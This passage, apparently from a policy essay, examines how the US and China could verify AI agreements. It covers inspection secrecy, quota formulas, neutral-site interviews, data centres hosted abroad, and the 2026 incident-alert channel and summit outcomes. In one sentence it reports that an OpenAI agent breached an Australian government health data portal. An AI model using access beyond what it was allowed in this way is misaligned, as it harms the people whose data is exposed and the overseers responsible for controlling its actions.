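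These secrets weaken the second step of the bargaining argument, at least for AI. China can read about where American data centres are, but it cannot see the trained models, the training code or the results of unpublished experiments. An inspector who saw them could save Chinese companies years of work. China could therefore gain a good deal from inspecting American laboratories, at the expense of American companies. In the example above, the open state might score 80 on the locations of its chips and 15 on its methods.

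Both sides would then worry about spying under cover of inspection. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technologies such as small satellites and AI can make this worse, because a tool that improves monitoring may also give its owner a military advantage. The remedy is to measure compliance without revealing much else. Baker thinks privacy-preserving ways of inspecting AI chips could largely deal with the secrecy problem, though researchers still have to develop them. In the model, such methods would make $T$ easier to reach, especially for the closed state, which starts further from it.

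### Unequal quotas, neutral ground and foreign data centres

Beijing would find it hard to accept a treaty that openly gave the two sides unequal inspection quotas. A formula that applied to both sides would be easier to defend. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe tied each country's quota to the number of military units and installations it had declared. An AI agreement could base inspections on how many data centres, chip purchases and electricity connections inspectors had been unable to confirm from public records. The closed state would receive more inspections at first and could reduce them by publishing more. However, the formula has a weakness, because a state could also reduce its inspections by publishing false records. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead sets the same annual limit on suspect-site inspections for every country, which would favour a closed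 state with more to check.

Interviews on neutral ground would let inspectors question a Chinese engineer in a place such as Singapore, without a Chinese security officer in the building. They would reveal less about China than a laboratory visit would, so they fit the model well. But each government would fear that the other was recruiting its engineers. Equal numbers of interviews would probably still reveal more about the United States, because American engineers could speak with less fear of punishment when they got home.

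Moving data centres abroad would do more to reduce the conflict between compliance and security. If Chinese companies trained their largest models in Malaysia, American inspectors could check the work without entering China. Astral Codex Ten describes a version of this in the *Plan A* scenario, where the two powers move chips to sites that both can audit, and other countries get to host data centres in return for following the rules. The inspected state gives up some control, because the host government could seize the chips. The arrangement also doesn't cover chips that stay in the inspected state.

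American policy is moving in the other direction. Trump said in November 2026 that his government would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Commerce Department has restricted Chinese organisations' access to advanced processors in overseas data centres, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports. Both measures would need to change before the two governments could use neutral sites.

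### The US–China talks since September 2026

A new AI dialogue between the United States and China was one of the main results of Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the only earlier round, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, and foreign ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that worries about access and verification could derail the new dialogue.

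On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed in New York that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls. Leaving them out avoided a quarrel, but it also removed one of the few things Washington could have offered in exchange for inspections. According to Roytburg, Xi badly wanted the controls loosened.

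Trump and Xi approved the channel that week in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls them an "AI Dialogue". Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither defines an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the channel with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which had an advantage because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

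The channel carries what each government chooses to tell the other, so it reproduces the imbalance between open and closed states. American incidents tend to become public. Hugging Face announced in July that it had been broken into, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. China would probably have learned of both without a hotline, but Washington might hear of a similar Chinese accident only if Beijing reported it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

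Bessent set out a slightly wider agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss keeping human judgement in control. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Two things came out of the meeting:

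- Bessent said that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.
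- Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reports that he gave no details or date. Asked what minimal safeguards would mean, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

Verification was discussed more outside the talks than in them. At the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to check each other's commitments. At the UN that month, 22 political leaders signed a declaration asking the organization to consider a body that could verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign, according to the Tribune. Neither the September texts nor the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention inspections,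 chip monitoring or a channel for employees to report violations.

On 24 November, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) described three ways to check AI commitments, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and still need testing with government and industry. The paper does not commit either government, but it gives negotiators a shared vocabulary. Soviet and American negotiators lacked one when Zorin and his counterparts argued over what an inspector could count.

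Trump and Xi were due to meet in early December for the fourth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).
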